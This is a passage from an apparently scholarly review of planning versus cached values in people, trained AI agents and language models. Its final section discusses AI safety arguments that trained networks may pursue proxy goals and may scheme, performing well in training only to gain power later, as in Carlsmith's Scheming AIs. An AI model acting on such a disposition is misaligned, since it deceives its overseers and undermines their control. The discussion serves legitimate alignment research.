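$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_Q\,\Delta Q + \theta_R\,\Delta R)}},$$

where $\Delta Q$ is the difference between the two keys' learned values. $\Delta R$ is the difference in how often the person has pressed each key after the same two preceding presses, and the two $\theta$s set the strength of each influence. Suppose the reward term is 1.6, and the repetition term is 0.8 towards whichever key continues the sequence. The model then comes close to what Frölich and colleagues observed on the second day:

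| The sequence leads to | Chose the better-paid key (2023 experiment) | Model with these settings |
|---|---|---|
| the better-paid key | 90.7% | 92% |
| neither (random blocks) | 84.0% | 83% |
| the worse-paid key | 68.1% | 69% |

With the same settings, the model predicts that people will continue the sequence 69% of the time when both keys pay equally well. Frölich and colleagues found that people did so 64% of the time when both keys paid badly, but only 50% of the time, which is chance level, when both paid well. Simple repetition does not explain that difference, and neither does a shortage of time, because people took longer to respond when both keys paid badly. Wagner and colleagues' version always paired a good key with a bad one, so it could not test for this difference.

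Wagner and colleagues found that models with a repetition term predicted choices better than models without one. They also found substantial evidence that 30 of the 60 people reduced the influence of the sequence when it led to the worse key, and evidence against this in 7. They inferred from response times that people leaned towards the sequence's key in advance when it was the better one, and took in evidence for the better key more slowly when that key was not the sequence's.

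Neither experiment tests planning, although choosing the better key is called goal-directed in both. In Wagner and colleagues' model, people learn the value of each key from prediction errors, so that value is cached. The experiments therefore show repetition competing with cached values. Everyone had the same time limit, so the results don't show what more time would have changed. In the earlier three-stage task, the group with only 700 milliseconds per response seemed to plan fewer steps ahead and use cached values for the remaining steps.

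### Acute stress

An early, influential finding that acute stress makes people act out of habit has not held up well in recent experiments. Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, tested 129 people. Participants first learned which key turned the screen blue or orange for each of ten pictures. Half then went through a stressful procedure, such as a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of a jury. Over 784 trials, everyone practiced pressing one key for each of eight pictures, to gain money or avoid losing it. Finally, with no money at stake, they had to produce a given color, which sometimes required the other key. Stress had no detectable effect on how strongly the practiced keys interfered, even among people whose level of the stress hormone cortisol rose most. The researchers calculated that a sample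 of this size gave them an 89% chance of detecting even a small effect on errors.

Schwabe and Wolf (2009) reported that stress favors habits over goal-directed behavior. Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023), in *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, repeated that experiment and a 2010 follow-up as closely as they could, with final samples of 80 and 95 people. People learned to choose symbols that delivered sips of chocolate milk or orange juice. They then ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full, and chose again without receiving either drink. The experimenters stressed people by having them hold one hand in ice water for up to three minutes while someone watched, criticized and filmed them. The stress came before learning in the 2009 design and after the meal in the 2010 design.

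In the original studies, stressed people kept choosing the symbol for the food they had just filled up on, and unstressed people chose it less. In both replications, even the unstressed people did not choose it less. The replications therefore can't show whether stress makes people more habitual, because there was no sign of planning for stress to reduce. Smeets and colleagues suggest that the meal may have made both drinks less appealing, which would leave people little reason to switch.

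Some studies find an effect of stress only in certain people. In a second 2013 study, Otto and colleagues gave people the two-step task after a stressful procedure. People with a larger rise in cortisol planned less, but only if they had a low working-memory capacity and so could keep relatively little in mind at once. Quaedflieg and colleagues later reported a similar pattern with a devaluation test. This fits the idea that stress uses up a resource that planning needs, and that some people have enough of it to keep planning under stress. However, Zwosta and colleagues note that when Radenbach and colleagues tested the same people with and without stress, the size of a person's cortisol response was related to their balance between habit and planning in both sessions. A strong cortisol response may therefore identify people who plan differently even without stress.

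The type of stress may also explain the mixed results. *Experimentally induced and real-world anxiety have no demonstrable effect on goal-directed behaviour* lists three earlier studies that found an effect and three that did not. The three that found an effect all combined ice water with an observer, while the other three used only one or the other. The combination raises cortisol more than ice water alone. But one of Zwosta and colleagues' two experiments also combined physical and social stress and did not produce the effect.

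Counting how many studies found an effect can also hide what the effect was. One of the three studies with an effect, *Stress enhances model-free reinforcement learning only after negative outcome*, found no change in planning, but stressed people were more inclined to avoid an option that had just turned out badly. The researchers attribute this to model-free learning. If stress only made planning harder, we would not expect an effect limited to bad outcomes.

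Stress might also affect what people learn. *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* (Meier, Staresina and colleagues, 2022) found that stress weakened the brain's representations of outcomes and strengthened those of responses. Someone who learned this way would have less information about outcomes to use when planning later. *Effects of acute stress on reward processing* (Schettino, Tarmati and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies of rodents and people. In people, stress had a marginal effect on how they valued rewards and no effect on how they learned from them. The analysis did not cover the balance between habits and planning.

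### Raising the stakes

Raising the stakes is a better way to tell the accounts apart. Suppose planning would gain the agent with the key 0.1 in reward but take time or effort worth 0.3. Multiplying the rewards by five on this trip alone raises the gain to 0.5, so the agent should plan. Multiplying every reward it can earn by five also raises the value of its time to 1.5, while the value of the effort stays at 0.3, so the agent should then plan only if planning takes effort rather than time.

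| Account | Rewards five times larger on this trip | All rewards five times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | no change | no change |
| Time | more planning | no change |
| Effort | more planning | more planning |

The first row shows the case where search noise grows with the rewards. Both variances are then 25 times larger, so the same method is still less uncertain.

Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017) raised the stakes on some trials of a two-step task, where a cue at the start signalled that rewards were worth five times as much. Ramakrishnan, Shaik and colleagues (2025) later adapted this version of the task in *Impaired arbitration between reward-related decision-making strategies in Alcohol Users*. Each trial begins in one of two places, and each place offers two spaceships, one to a red planet and one to a purple planet. The reward on each planet changes gradually. After finding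 a good reward on the red planet, a planner will return there from either starting place, while an agent with only cached values has to learn about each starting place separately.

People planned more on the high-stakes trials in a task where planning earned more than caching, but not in the original two-step task, where planning earns no more. This counts against the plain variance rule and rules out a simple habit of thinking harder whenever more money is at stake. Keramati and colleagues' time-based rule explains only part of the result. It assumes that planning always reveals an action's true value, so it would predict more planning at high stakes even in the original task. People seem to estimate how much planning helps in the task at hand.

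*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found a similar effect. People planned more in a new task that rewarded planning than in the original task. The researchers suggest that people may store a value for each method, based on the rewards it has brought. They also note that the new task had predictable transitions and negative rewards, either of which might have led people to plan without weighing the benefits against the effort. Varying the stakes within one task avoids that problem.

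*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) argues that value can be used to choose between competing systems as well as between actions. The stakes experiments fit this view, but they don't show whether people plan less to save time or to save effort. Both explanations predict more planning on high-stakes trials, because high-stakes and low-stakes trials were randomly mixed. Raising the rewards for a whole session, including whatever people could earn by finishing sooner, would help distinguish the two explanations.

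Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared 47 people who drank alcohol several times a month or more with 34 who drank rarely or never. The non-drinkers planned more when the stakes were high, but the drinkers did not. The groups earned about the same and did not differ reliably in how much they planned at either level of stakes ($p = 0.06$ on low-stakes trials and $0.54$ on high-stakes ones). The result therefore concerns how people adjust their planning to the stakes, and is not evidence that drinkers plan less. It also can't show that alcohol was the cause. About a quarter of the drinkers and none of the non-drinkers were over 40, and earlier work found that this kind of adjustment declines with age, although age did not correlate with the planning scores in this sample.

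### Temporary shortages and lasting limits

Mental load and time pressure limit computation for seconds or minutes, usually in people who have already learned how the task works. Otto and colleagues found that people can plan less on one trial and more on the next. When an agent has had little computation from the start, the shortage also affects what it learns and stores.

Stress experiments come slightly closer to testing a lasting shortage of computation when the stress comes before learning, as in Schwabe and Wolf's 2009 study and Zwosta and colleagues' practice phase. But even then the shortage lasts only about an hour, in people who have spent their lives learning to plan. Economides and colleagues' first group did a second task on three successive days and came to plan more under that load. They also did twice as many trials without the second task, so they had plenty of chances to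 learn and practice planning undisturbed.

Comparisons between people offer some evidence about long-term stress. *How Accumulated Real Life Stress Experience and Cognitive Speed Interact* reports on 95 healthy people who listed the stressful events in their lives. Those with many such events planned less if they also scored low on a test of mental speed. The stress may have reduced their planning, but something else in their lives could have affected both their stress and their planning.

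A better test would limit planning throughout learning and then remove the limit. Suppose the rooms that the key opens become worthless. An agent that knows which rooms the key opens, but has been too rushed to think about them, can use the extra time to work out that the key is now useless. Extra time alone will not help an agent that stored a high value for the key without learning what it opens, because that agent has no model of the rooms to plan with.

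## Measuring how much trained AI agents plan

Researchers can switch off an AI agent's planning during learning, afterwards or both, while leaving everything else in place. In experiments on people, they can only make planning harder. They can also give an AI agent more time to compute, or examine the numbers inside it while it chooses.

### Removing search

MuZero is a program that learns to play games using its own model of them. In each situation, its neural network supplies a cached value and a policy, which is a cached tendency to take certain actions. MuZero then runs a Monte Carlo tree search, using the policy to decide which actions to simulate and the cached value to rate the situations where the simulation stops. Afterwards, it trains the network to predict what the search found.

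Search can therefore provide better answers for the network to learn from, choose the actions that generate experience during training, and choose actions after training. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested these three uses separately on eight tasks, including two Atari games, Go on a small board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and three simulated bodies to control. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network got 0% and the full program got 100%.

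| Where MuZero used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead to compute what to learn) | 46.7% |
| Computing what to learn | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Search added about 44 points when used during training, but only about 10 when used at the moment of choice. Planning therefore helped mainly by training the policy network, which could then usually act well without search. Similarly, the people in Zhu and colleagues' mazes came to rely on cached values for routes they had found by planning. Search after training still made a large difference in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum.

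During training, searching only two steps ahead was enough for reasonable performance in Go and Sokoban. More search after training could lower scores. When Hamrick and colleagues let the trained agents run 625 simulations per move, far more than in training, the median score fell 4.7 points below its usual level. Errors in the learned model may have built up over long simulations, but replacing the model with the real game raised scores by only about 2 points.

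Errors in the cached values mattered more. When the researchers replaced the tree search with one that tries every action in turn, whether or not the policy favors it, performance collapsed. In Sokoban, five simulations were enough to look one step ahead along every action and pick the one with the highest cached value, but this worked much worse than following the policy without search. This was probably because the network had seldom been trained on the results of actions its policy avoided, so its values for them were poor.

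These experiments mostly tested agents on the tasks they had trained on, where cached values should do best. In one exception, agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man game had to play in new mazes. Searching with the real game as the model helped them somewhat, especially if they had seen few mazes, but they still scored much lower than agents trained directly on the new mazes.

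### Chess without search

A network can store enough about chess to rate moves without any search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network to predict the value that Stockfish, a leading chess engine, gives to each legal move. The training set contained about 15 billion of these values, which took Stockfish the equivalent of 8,864 days to compute. The network can't have memorized the answers, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training set.

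The researchers also tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, two programs that normally search, with and without search. The scores are Elo ratings, on which a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as many points as the opponent.

| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

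A value network evaluates positions, so choosing a move with it means evaluating the position after each legal move, which is already one step of planning. Adding 400 simulations to Leela's value network raised its Elo rating by 440 points, enough to score about 93% against the same network without the simulations. In the same tournament, the network trained on Stockfish's values was rated 2,299 and Stockfish 2,711, so the network had stored much, but not all, of what Stockfish finds by searching.

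Such ratings depend heavily on the opponents. The same network reached 2,895 in fast online games against people. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, therefore call such searchless networks "master" rather than "grandmaster" players. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a recent Leela network, using only its policy, won all five of its games against a human rated above 2,100, but five games is a small sample. Puzzle scores can be misleading too. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a network further on puzzles alone, it solved more of them but lost about 260 points of playing strength.

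The strongest chess programs still search. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues report in *Chessformer* (2026) that a new network, used with search, added over 100 points to Leela's strength and helped it beat Stockfish in major tournaments. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that rates 1,658 when it follows its policy without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. A much smaller network, trained to imitate the large one, reached 2,697 with 10,000 searches, over 1,000 points above the large network without search.

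The effect of removing search therefore depends on how good the network is and how much search the researchers remove, so they can't treat it as a fixed percentage of planning in the agent.

### Trading training for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board, and varied how much they searched during play. Networks trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much computation during play, until there was no search left to remove.

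This is amortization, and the same kind of calculation shows when it pays. Let training take $T$ units of computation and each move take $s$. Over $n$ moves, the extra training saves computation if

$$10T + \frac{ns}{15} < T + ns,$$

which means $n$ must be greater than about $9.6\,T/s$. If the original training took as much computation as a million moves, the agent has to play about 9.6 million moves before the extra training pays for itself. Jones had expected search to be much the cheaper of the two, since it has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet.

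Two agents can therefore play equally well while one relies on its cache and the other on planning, so readers cannot tell from a score alone which method an agent uses. The exchange rate comes from one game with fixed rules and may be worse where the rules change, because each change makes some of the training obsolete.

### Giving a network time to think

An agent may also plan without a removable search procedure. Arthur Guez and colleagues explored this possibility in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). They trained a network with ordinary model-free reinforcement learning and gave it no model of the world or instructions for searching, but its design allowed repeated computation. In the version that later researchers studied most, three layers process the board three times before each move.

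Sokoban is a hard test for such a network. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse but cannot pull them, so one careless push into a corner can make the level impossible. Most of these studies use a version with four boxes.

Researchers measure planning by keeping the agent still at the start of a level while its network processes the same picture several times. The repeated picture adds no new information about the level, so any improvement must come from the extra computation. Guez and colleagues found that showing the network the first picture ten times raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7% (cited in Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*).

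The benefit of extra thinking time changes with training. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) compared eight extra thinking steps with none, and found that a benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps. After that, the benefit grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network learned to solve medium levels in the time it normally had. If so, a small benefit from extra time may mean that an agent doesn't plan, or that it plans well enough not to need the extra time.

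Extra time could also help for reasons other than planning. For example, a network might need several passes just to work out which squares a box can reach. Researchers have to examine the network's internal workings to find out what the extra computation does.

### Looking inside the network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) call a network a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

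They first looked for plans by testing whether the network's internal activity predicted, for each square of the board, which way the network would next push a box off that square, if at all. They used linear probes, which predict an answer from a weighted sum of their inputs. A probe might work out the answer by itself, so for comparison they gave other probes only the picture of the board. The probes given the network's activity did far better, and their combined predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

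The routes also changed as the network computed. In some levels, the network started with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps in each of 1,000 levels, the probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate. The network seemed to extend routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

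A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the plans to test whether the network used them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's internal activity to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. At the last layer, this made the player take the long route in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. When the long route was for a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The effect on boxes was weaker at the first layer, with figures of 56.2% and 31.5%.

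Taufeeque and colleagues then traced much of the planning procedure. They found groups of internal units, which they call path channels, that each represent one direction of movement. A high value at a square means that a box or the player will move in that direction from there. To test the labels, they erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, which reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing all the channels with other roles reduced it by 10.5%. There are more path channels than other channels, but erasing only as many path channels as there are others still reduced it by 41.3%.

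The connections between these channels extend a route one square at a time. They encode where each move leads, so they contain part of a model of the world. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it, so another route can take over. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four more networks trained from different starting points.

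### Model-free training and cached control

In studies of people and animals, "model-free" describes control by cached values. In machine learning, it usually describes how an agent was trained. Model-free training adjusts a network's connections so that it earns more reward, but doesn't specify what the network should compute when it chooses. It can therefore produce an agent that plans, if simulating the consequences of actions earns more reward than using cached values.

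Suppose a network like the Sokoban one has learned to fetch keys in thousands of buildings, each shown on a map that marks which locks the key fits. If someone changes the locks, the map changes too, so the network could detect that every route through the locked doors is now blocked and take the long way round on the first trip. It would pass the test of changed locks as a planner does, even though its training was model-free.

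Conversely, MuZero has a model and trains with search, yet it could act well from its policy alone in most of the tasks Hamrick and colleagues tested. Researchers therefore can't infer how an agent chooses actions from how it was trained.

A chess network without a visible search procedure may still do a little planning, for as many steps as its fixed number of layers allows. Miłosz and colleagues discuss evidence from Erik Jenner and colleagues that a Leela network represents good future moves within a single pass. They also discuss a study in which the middle layers of a Leela network often found the winning move in a puzzle, but the last layer favored a safer one.

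It is uncertain how commonly trained agents learn to plan. Sokoban suits a network whose internal layout matches the board, and planning is useful on every new level. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

### Planning in language-model agents

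When an agent built on a language model plans explicitly, it writes the plan as text. Researchers can count the words, forbid them or charge for them. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, propose that the agent should write a new plan when

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(c,p_{\text{new}}) - V(c,p_{\text{old}})\bigr] > C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}.$$

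Here $V(c,p)$ is the agent's expected reward in situation $c$ if it follows plan $p$. The terms on the right are penalties for the text the agent generates, the time this takes, and the instability from changing plans too often. This is the value of computation, where the computation is writing a plan. The last penalty is unusual, and arises because a language model tends to follow whatever plan it has just written, even a bad one that an ideal agent would ignore.

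The researchers tested this with Llama-3.3-70B, a language model they didn't train further. They told it to plan at every step, at longer intervals (every second, fourth or eighth step, and so on), or never. It did 100 runs in each of two environments: Crafter, a survival game resembling Minecraft, and a search through a network of places where it could see only its immediate surroundings. In both, it did best when it planned at intermediate intervals. The scores did not penalize the model for the text it wrote, and the games waited for it to finish, so neither the extra text nor the extra time can explain why planning at every step did worse. In the second environment, the model also retraced its steps most often when it planned at every step, which fits the idea of instability.

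A simple calculation shows how a best interval can arise. Suppose each new plan costs the agent 0.5 units, including the disruption, and following an old plan loses 0.04 units per step for every step since the agent made it. If it plans every $k$ steps, its average loss per step is

$$\frac{0.5}{k} + 0.04\cdot\frac{k-1}{2}.$$

This is 0.5 if the agent plans at every step, 0.18 if it plans at every fifth and about 0.41 if it plans at every twentieth, so planning at every fifth step is best. An agent that could tell when its plan had gone wrong would do better still, because it could keep a good plan for longer and drop a bad one immediately.

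When told to plan only when necessary, the model usually planned either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, in two stages. It first imitated 1,024 games in which a larger model had planned at varying intervals, then learned by reinforcement, with a penalty for the length of its plans. After reinforcement learning, a model that could choose when to plan did better than one that never planned, but it did worse if the imitation stage was skipped. With both stages, it also slightly outscored the untrained 70-billion-parameter model (0.387 against 0.379) while writing 85% less text.

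The trained model acted on its plans. When people wrote plans for it, it collected diamonds, the final goal in Crafter, which it never did on its own. In the Sokoban interventions, changing the plan also changed what the player did.

The amount of written planning is a poor measure of how much an agent plans. Higher penalties made the model write fewer and shorter plans without much loss of performance. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that it had begun to do the necessary reasoning within the network. We can't tell from the text whether it was simulating consequences there or had learned good responses to familiar situations and no longer needed to simulate them.

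### Rewarding useful reasoning

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, applied the value of computation to the reasoning that a model writes before it answers a question. If $x$ is the question, $y$ the correct answer and $z$ the reasoning, its reward is

$$\log \pi(y\mid z,x) - \log \pi(y\mid x) - \gamma\,l(z),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer, $l(z)$ is the length of the reasoning in tokens (words or parts of words), and $\gamma$ is the cost of each token. Suppose some reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8. The benefit is $\log 4$, or about 1.39, so at a cost of 0.01 per token the reasoning is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 139 tokens. If the model was already 80% likely to answer correctly, even reasoning that made it certain would be worth only 22 tokens.

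For each question, the model wrote four pieces of reasoning, and the researchers trained it on those with above-average rewards. They compared this method with STaR, which trains a model on reasoning that led to a correct answer, whatever its length. The averages over science, common-sense, mathematics and logic questions were:

| Model and method | Accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, examples only | 34.8% | 262 |
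| Llama-3.2-3B, STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, value of computation | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, examples only | 56.4% | 254 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, value of computation | 63.5% | 146 |

The accuracy gains over STaR are within the margin of error, but the reductions in length are clear. The models shortened their reasoning most on questions that a model could answer correctly without it, by as much as 50% for the smaller model.

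Calculating this reward requires the correct answer, so a model can't calculate it for a new question. It has to rely on a tendency learned from earlier questions, like the people who learned how many clicks were worthwhile in He and colleagues' mazes.

Both training studies used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence about how the largest current models set their own effort. Paglieri and colleagues found that a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also performed best at intermediate planning frequencies, but the researchers set the frequency. To test how well a model sets its own effort, an experimenter could measure how its success rises with computation, as *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* proposes, then let the model decide how long to reason and check whether it stops near the point where more reasoning isn't worth the extra computation.

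### Adding a world model to a trained policy

Two studies from 2026 ran Hamrick and colleagues' last comparison in reverse. They took policies that normally act without planning and added a model that predicts the results of their actions.

In *MA-WAM*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a world model to choose between a trained policy's proposals for teams of simulated agents that have to cooperate. The policy proposes eight sequences of joint actions, and the world model predicts the total reward from each over at most eight steps. The team performs the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. This raised the average reward in 26 of 30 settings, with a mean gain of 22.0%. The world model's choices also did better than random choices from the eight proposals in 23 settings, so random choice does not explain the improvement.

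The study also compared planning with caching directly. In ten settings, the researchers ranked the same eight proposals using a learned value for the current action instead of the world model. The world model did better in all ten. Its advantage over the original policy was usually larger when the policy had learned from poor examples, and small when the policy was already close to the best possible score. Deeper planning would not necessarily have helped, because the model's predictions became less reliable further ahead. The correlation between the predicted and actual ranking of sequences fell from 0.81 at eight steps to 0.65 at sixteen.

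Results with robots are less encouraging. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied a model that proposes actions for a robot in a simulated kitchen, along with images of each action's predicted result. They tried 16 proposed actions at each of 48 decision points, resetting the simulation to the same point each time. Choosing at random led to success 68.9% of the time. Always choosing a successful action where one existed would have raised this to 79.2%. The difference of 10.3 percentage points is the value of perfect information about the proposals.

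Choosing by the model's own learned value recovered none of this difference. It succeeded 66.7% of the time, as did choosing with a separate vision-language model that judged progress from the images. But only 6 of the 48 decision points had both successful and unsuccessful options, so this test could hardly show whether either method was better than chance. In a second test with 64 decision points, random choice succeeded 50.2% of the time, choosing by the learned value 51.6% and the best possible choice 59.4%.

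An agent can predict consequences and still gain almost nothing if it can't tell which predicted outcome is better. The researchers could not determine whether the images lacked the important differences or the scoring methods failed to detect them.

### Lookahead and the value of where it ends

Removing search, adding computation and looking inside a network can all show that an agent looks ahead, but not how it values the situations it foresees. MuZero uses a cached value to rate the last situation in each simulation, and switching its search on or off doesn't change that value. Zou and colleagues' planner adds up predicted rewards without using a cached value for the last situation, but it evaluates only the sequences that its trained policy proposes.

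The Sokoban network plans routes to targets, but nothing in its training required it to work out whether a target was worth reaching, because a box on a target always earned a reward. Its preference for short routes seems to be built in as well. Training deducted 0.1 units of reward for each step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the path channels subtract this penalty. The network tends to pick a short route because that route is the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths. If long routes became the better ones, the network would presumably keep choosing short ones until it was retrained.

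The example of the key shows what the measurements leave out. Suppose three agents know that the rooms have just become worthless. The first uses only cached values. The second plans as far as opening a door and uses a cached value for entering the room. The third plans all the way to the room's contents.

| Measurement | Cached values only | Plans to the door | Plans to the contents |
|---|---|---|---|
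| Switching off planning in a hard task | no effect | does worse | does worse |
| Extra time in a hard task | no effect | does better | does better |
| Looking inside for future steps | none | present | present |
| Rooms lose their worth | fetches the key | fetches the key | leaves the key |

Only the last row, a devaluation test, separates the second agent from the third. A similar test for a chess program would change the rules so that queens can move only one square at a time, and give the new rules to the search without retraining the value network. If the program looks ten moves ahead, it will use the queen correctly for those ten moves, but may still give up too much to have a queen at the end of them, because the value network still values queens under the old rules. More search should reduce this mistake only when it reaches far enough to show that the queen no longer helps to win.

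An experimenter could tell a language-model agent in Crafter that it can no longer make tools from iron, then check that the agent can repeat this and explain the consequences. If the agent then writes a careful plan for reaching the nearest iron, it is planning how to get something whose value it has not reconsidered.

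## Does limited computation force agents to cache instrumental value?

If an agent has cached a high value for a means, such as the key, it may plan a clever route to the key after the key has stopped being useful. Some AI safety researchers argue that limited computation pushes trained systems towards valuing means in this way. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest version of the argument. It considers a neural network that has learned to plan towards a goal of its own, which may differ from the goal its designers trained it on. Training can save such a network computation by identifying in advance what tends to lead to the designers' goal and making the network directly pursue those things, which the paper calls proxies.

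Their example is human evolution. Evolution selects for spreading genes, but people care directly about food, company and avoiding pain. If early humans had cared only about their genes, they would have had to work out how each of these things helped spread them. A child would avoid stubbing its toe only after realizing that the injury might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

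### The argument step by step

With some points from other writers, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent has a limited amount of computation for each decision.
2. Some means, such as money or keys, are useful in many different tasks.
3. Storing the worth of such a means takes less computation than working it out again each time.
4. Training, or a designer, therefore favors agents that store it.
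5. What these agents store is a value, rather than a policy, a plan or a fact about what the means leads to.
6. The stored value then guides the agent's choices, even where the means is no longer useful.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that proxies save computation, so training may favor them if the link between proxy and goal is fairly stable. They assume that the network stores the proxies as goals. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) point out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that many real-world tasks require resources, so training could consistently reinforce a goal of acquiring them. This supports the claim that some means recur, but their reasoning depends on how well a goal correlates with reward and would apply even if computation were unlimited.

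### Whether the limit matters to a fast agent

An agent with plenty of computation may have no reason to cache. In the earlier calculation, working out the key's worth took 0.3 units per use, and relying on the cached value lost 0.05 through error. If the agent computed a hundred times faster, planning would take 0.003 units, so planning every time would be better.

The best reply is that however much computation an agent has, some tasks need more. With four actions per step, a hundred times as much computation lets an agent search only about three steps further. If the benefit of the key arrives 50 steps later, a full search would cover $4^{50}$ sequences, or about $10^{30}$. Subgoals would greatly shorten the search, but the agent has to know where to put them. Beren Millidge's post *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* adds that planning works less well where outcomes are partly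 random or the agent can't observe everything. Millidge expects advanced AI to combine planning with learned policies or values, but says there is no good model of how best to balance them for a fixed amount of computation.

When an agent stops searching, it has to judge the situations it has reached. It could treat everything afterwards as worthless, or simulate random actions from there, and neither method needs a cache. But random actions seldom take a key to the right door, so simulating them would undervalue the key. To do better, the agent needs something it learned earlier, which could be a value or a policy for continuing the simulation.

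### Keeping a result for one task

A temporary cache may be enough. Suppose the agent calculates the key's value once when it enters a building, then uses the answer in 30 choices before it leaves. Planning then takes 0.01 units per choice instead of 0.3. A permanent value would save only that one calculation per building. If it takes 6 units to acquire and loses 0.05 units in each building, the agent would need 24 buildings to recover the 6 units.

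If an agent keeps a cached value for only one task, the value can be out of date only until that task ends. This is a good safeguard for a short task, such as searching a building, but a poor one for a long task, such as running a company for ten years.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith considers a network that does well in training only because it has worked out that this will bring it power later. The network could work this out every time, or it could cache the conclusion. Carlsmith suggests that once the cached conclusion produces good behavior, further training might make it permanent and remove the goal it came from.

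### How much computation caching saves

Caching may save very little computation. In Carlsmith's example, a network performs up to 10,000 sequential steps for each input and needs at least ten of them to conclude that it should do well in training. Ten steps are about 0.1% of the total. The ten-step figure is an assumption, and Carlsmith calls the calculation initial and hazy.

Yudkowsky, in *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, argues that pursuing a goal as a means takes a competent planner little more computation than pursuing it for its own sake. An agent that gathers metal to make paperclips has to build probes, lay rails and load carts without letting any of these steps spoil a later one. An agent that wanted metal for its own sake would have to do the same. The paperclip maker must also check that the metal will still be usable for paperclips, but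 this adds only one condition to a long list. Yudkowsky accepts that the planner can often ignore the final goal, for instance while deciding how to lay the rails, as long as none of its options could seriously harm that goal.

These examples differ from the stubbed toe in what the agent already knows. Early humans could not have known about genes, but the paperclip maker knows what the metal is for. Discovering such a connection may take a lot of computation, but an agent can then store it as a fact and check it quickly.

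If the agent has already spent 60 units discovering that the key opens the rooms, it can work out the key's worth for 0.01 units per trip. Storing the value as well would save only that 0.01 and lose 0.05 through error, so the agent should store just the fact. But an agent that learns the value from rewards, without discovering the connection between the key and the rooms, saves the whole 60 units. The argument from limited computation is therefore strongest where the connection is hard to discover. It is weak for something like money, because any agent that has learned much about the world knows what money is for.

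### Whether training would favor the saving

Yudkowsky adds that even if keeping the final goal in view took 5% more computation, a competent agent should accept that. This is a good reply if the agent already has the final goal and is designing its own subsystems. But training favors whatever earns more reward during training. Suppose checking whether the key works reduces reward by 0.01, and fetching a useless key reduces it by 8. Agents that check will earn more if the key is useless in more than one training building in 800, but slightly less if it always works in training, no matter how often people change the locks after training.

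Either difference may be too small to affect the result. On a trip worth 10 units, 0.01 is 0.1% of the reward. Carlsmith points out that other influences, such as how early the developers stop training, could easily outweigh savings of this size. Developers could make computation matter more by penalizing slow networks. Hubinger and colleagues say this penalty makes a network less likely to plan at all, but makes one that does plan more likely to pursue proxies.

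Varied tasks make planning more attractive. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which training has a total of $P$ units of optimization to spend on $N$ tasks, each needing a different policy. Training can also build a search procedure into the network. A procedure that contributes $x$ units to every task takes $f(x)$ units to build, so each task receives

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x.$$

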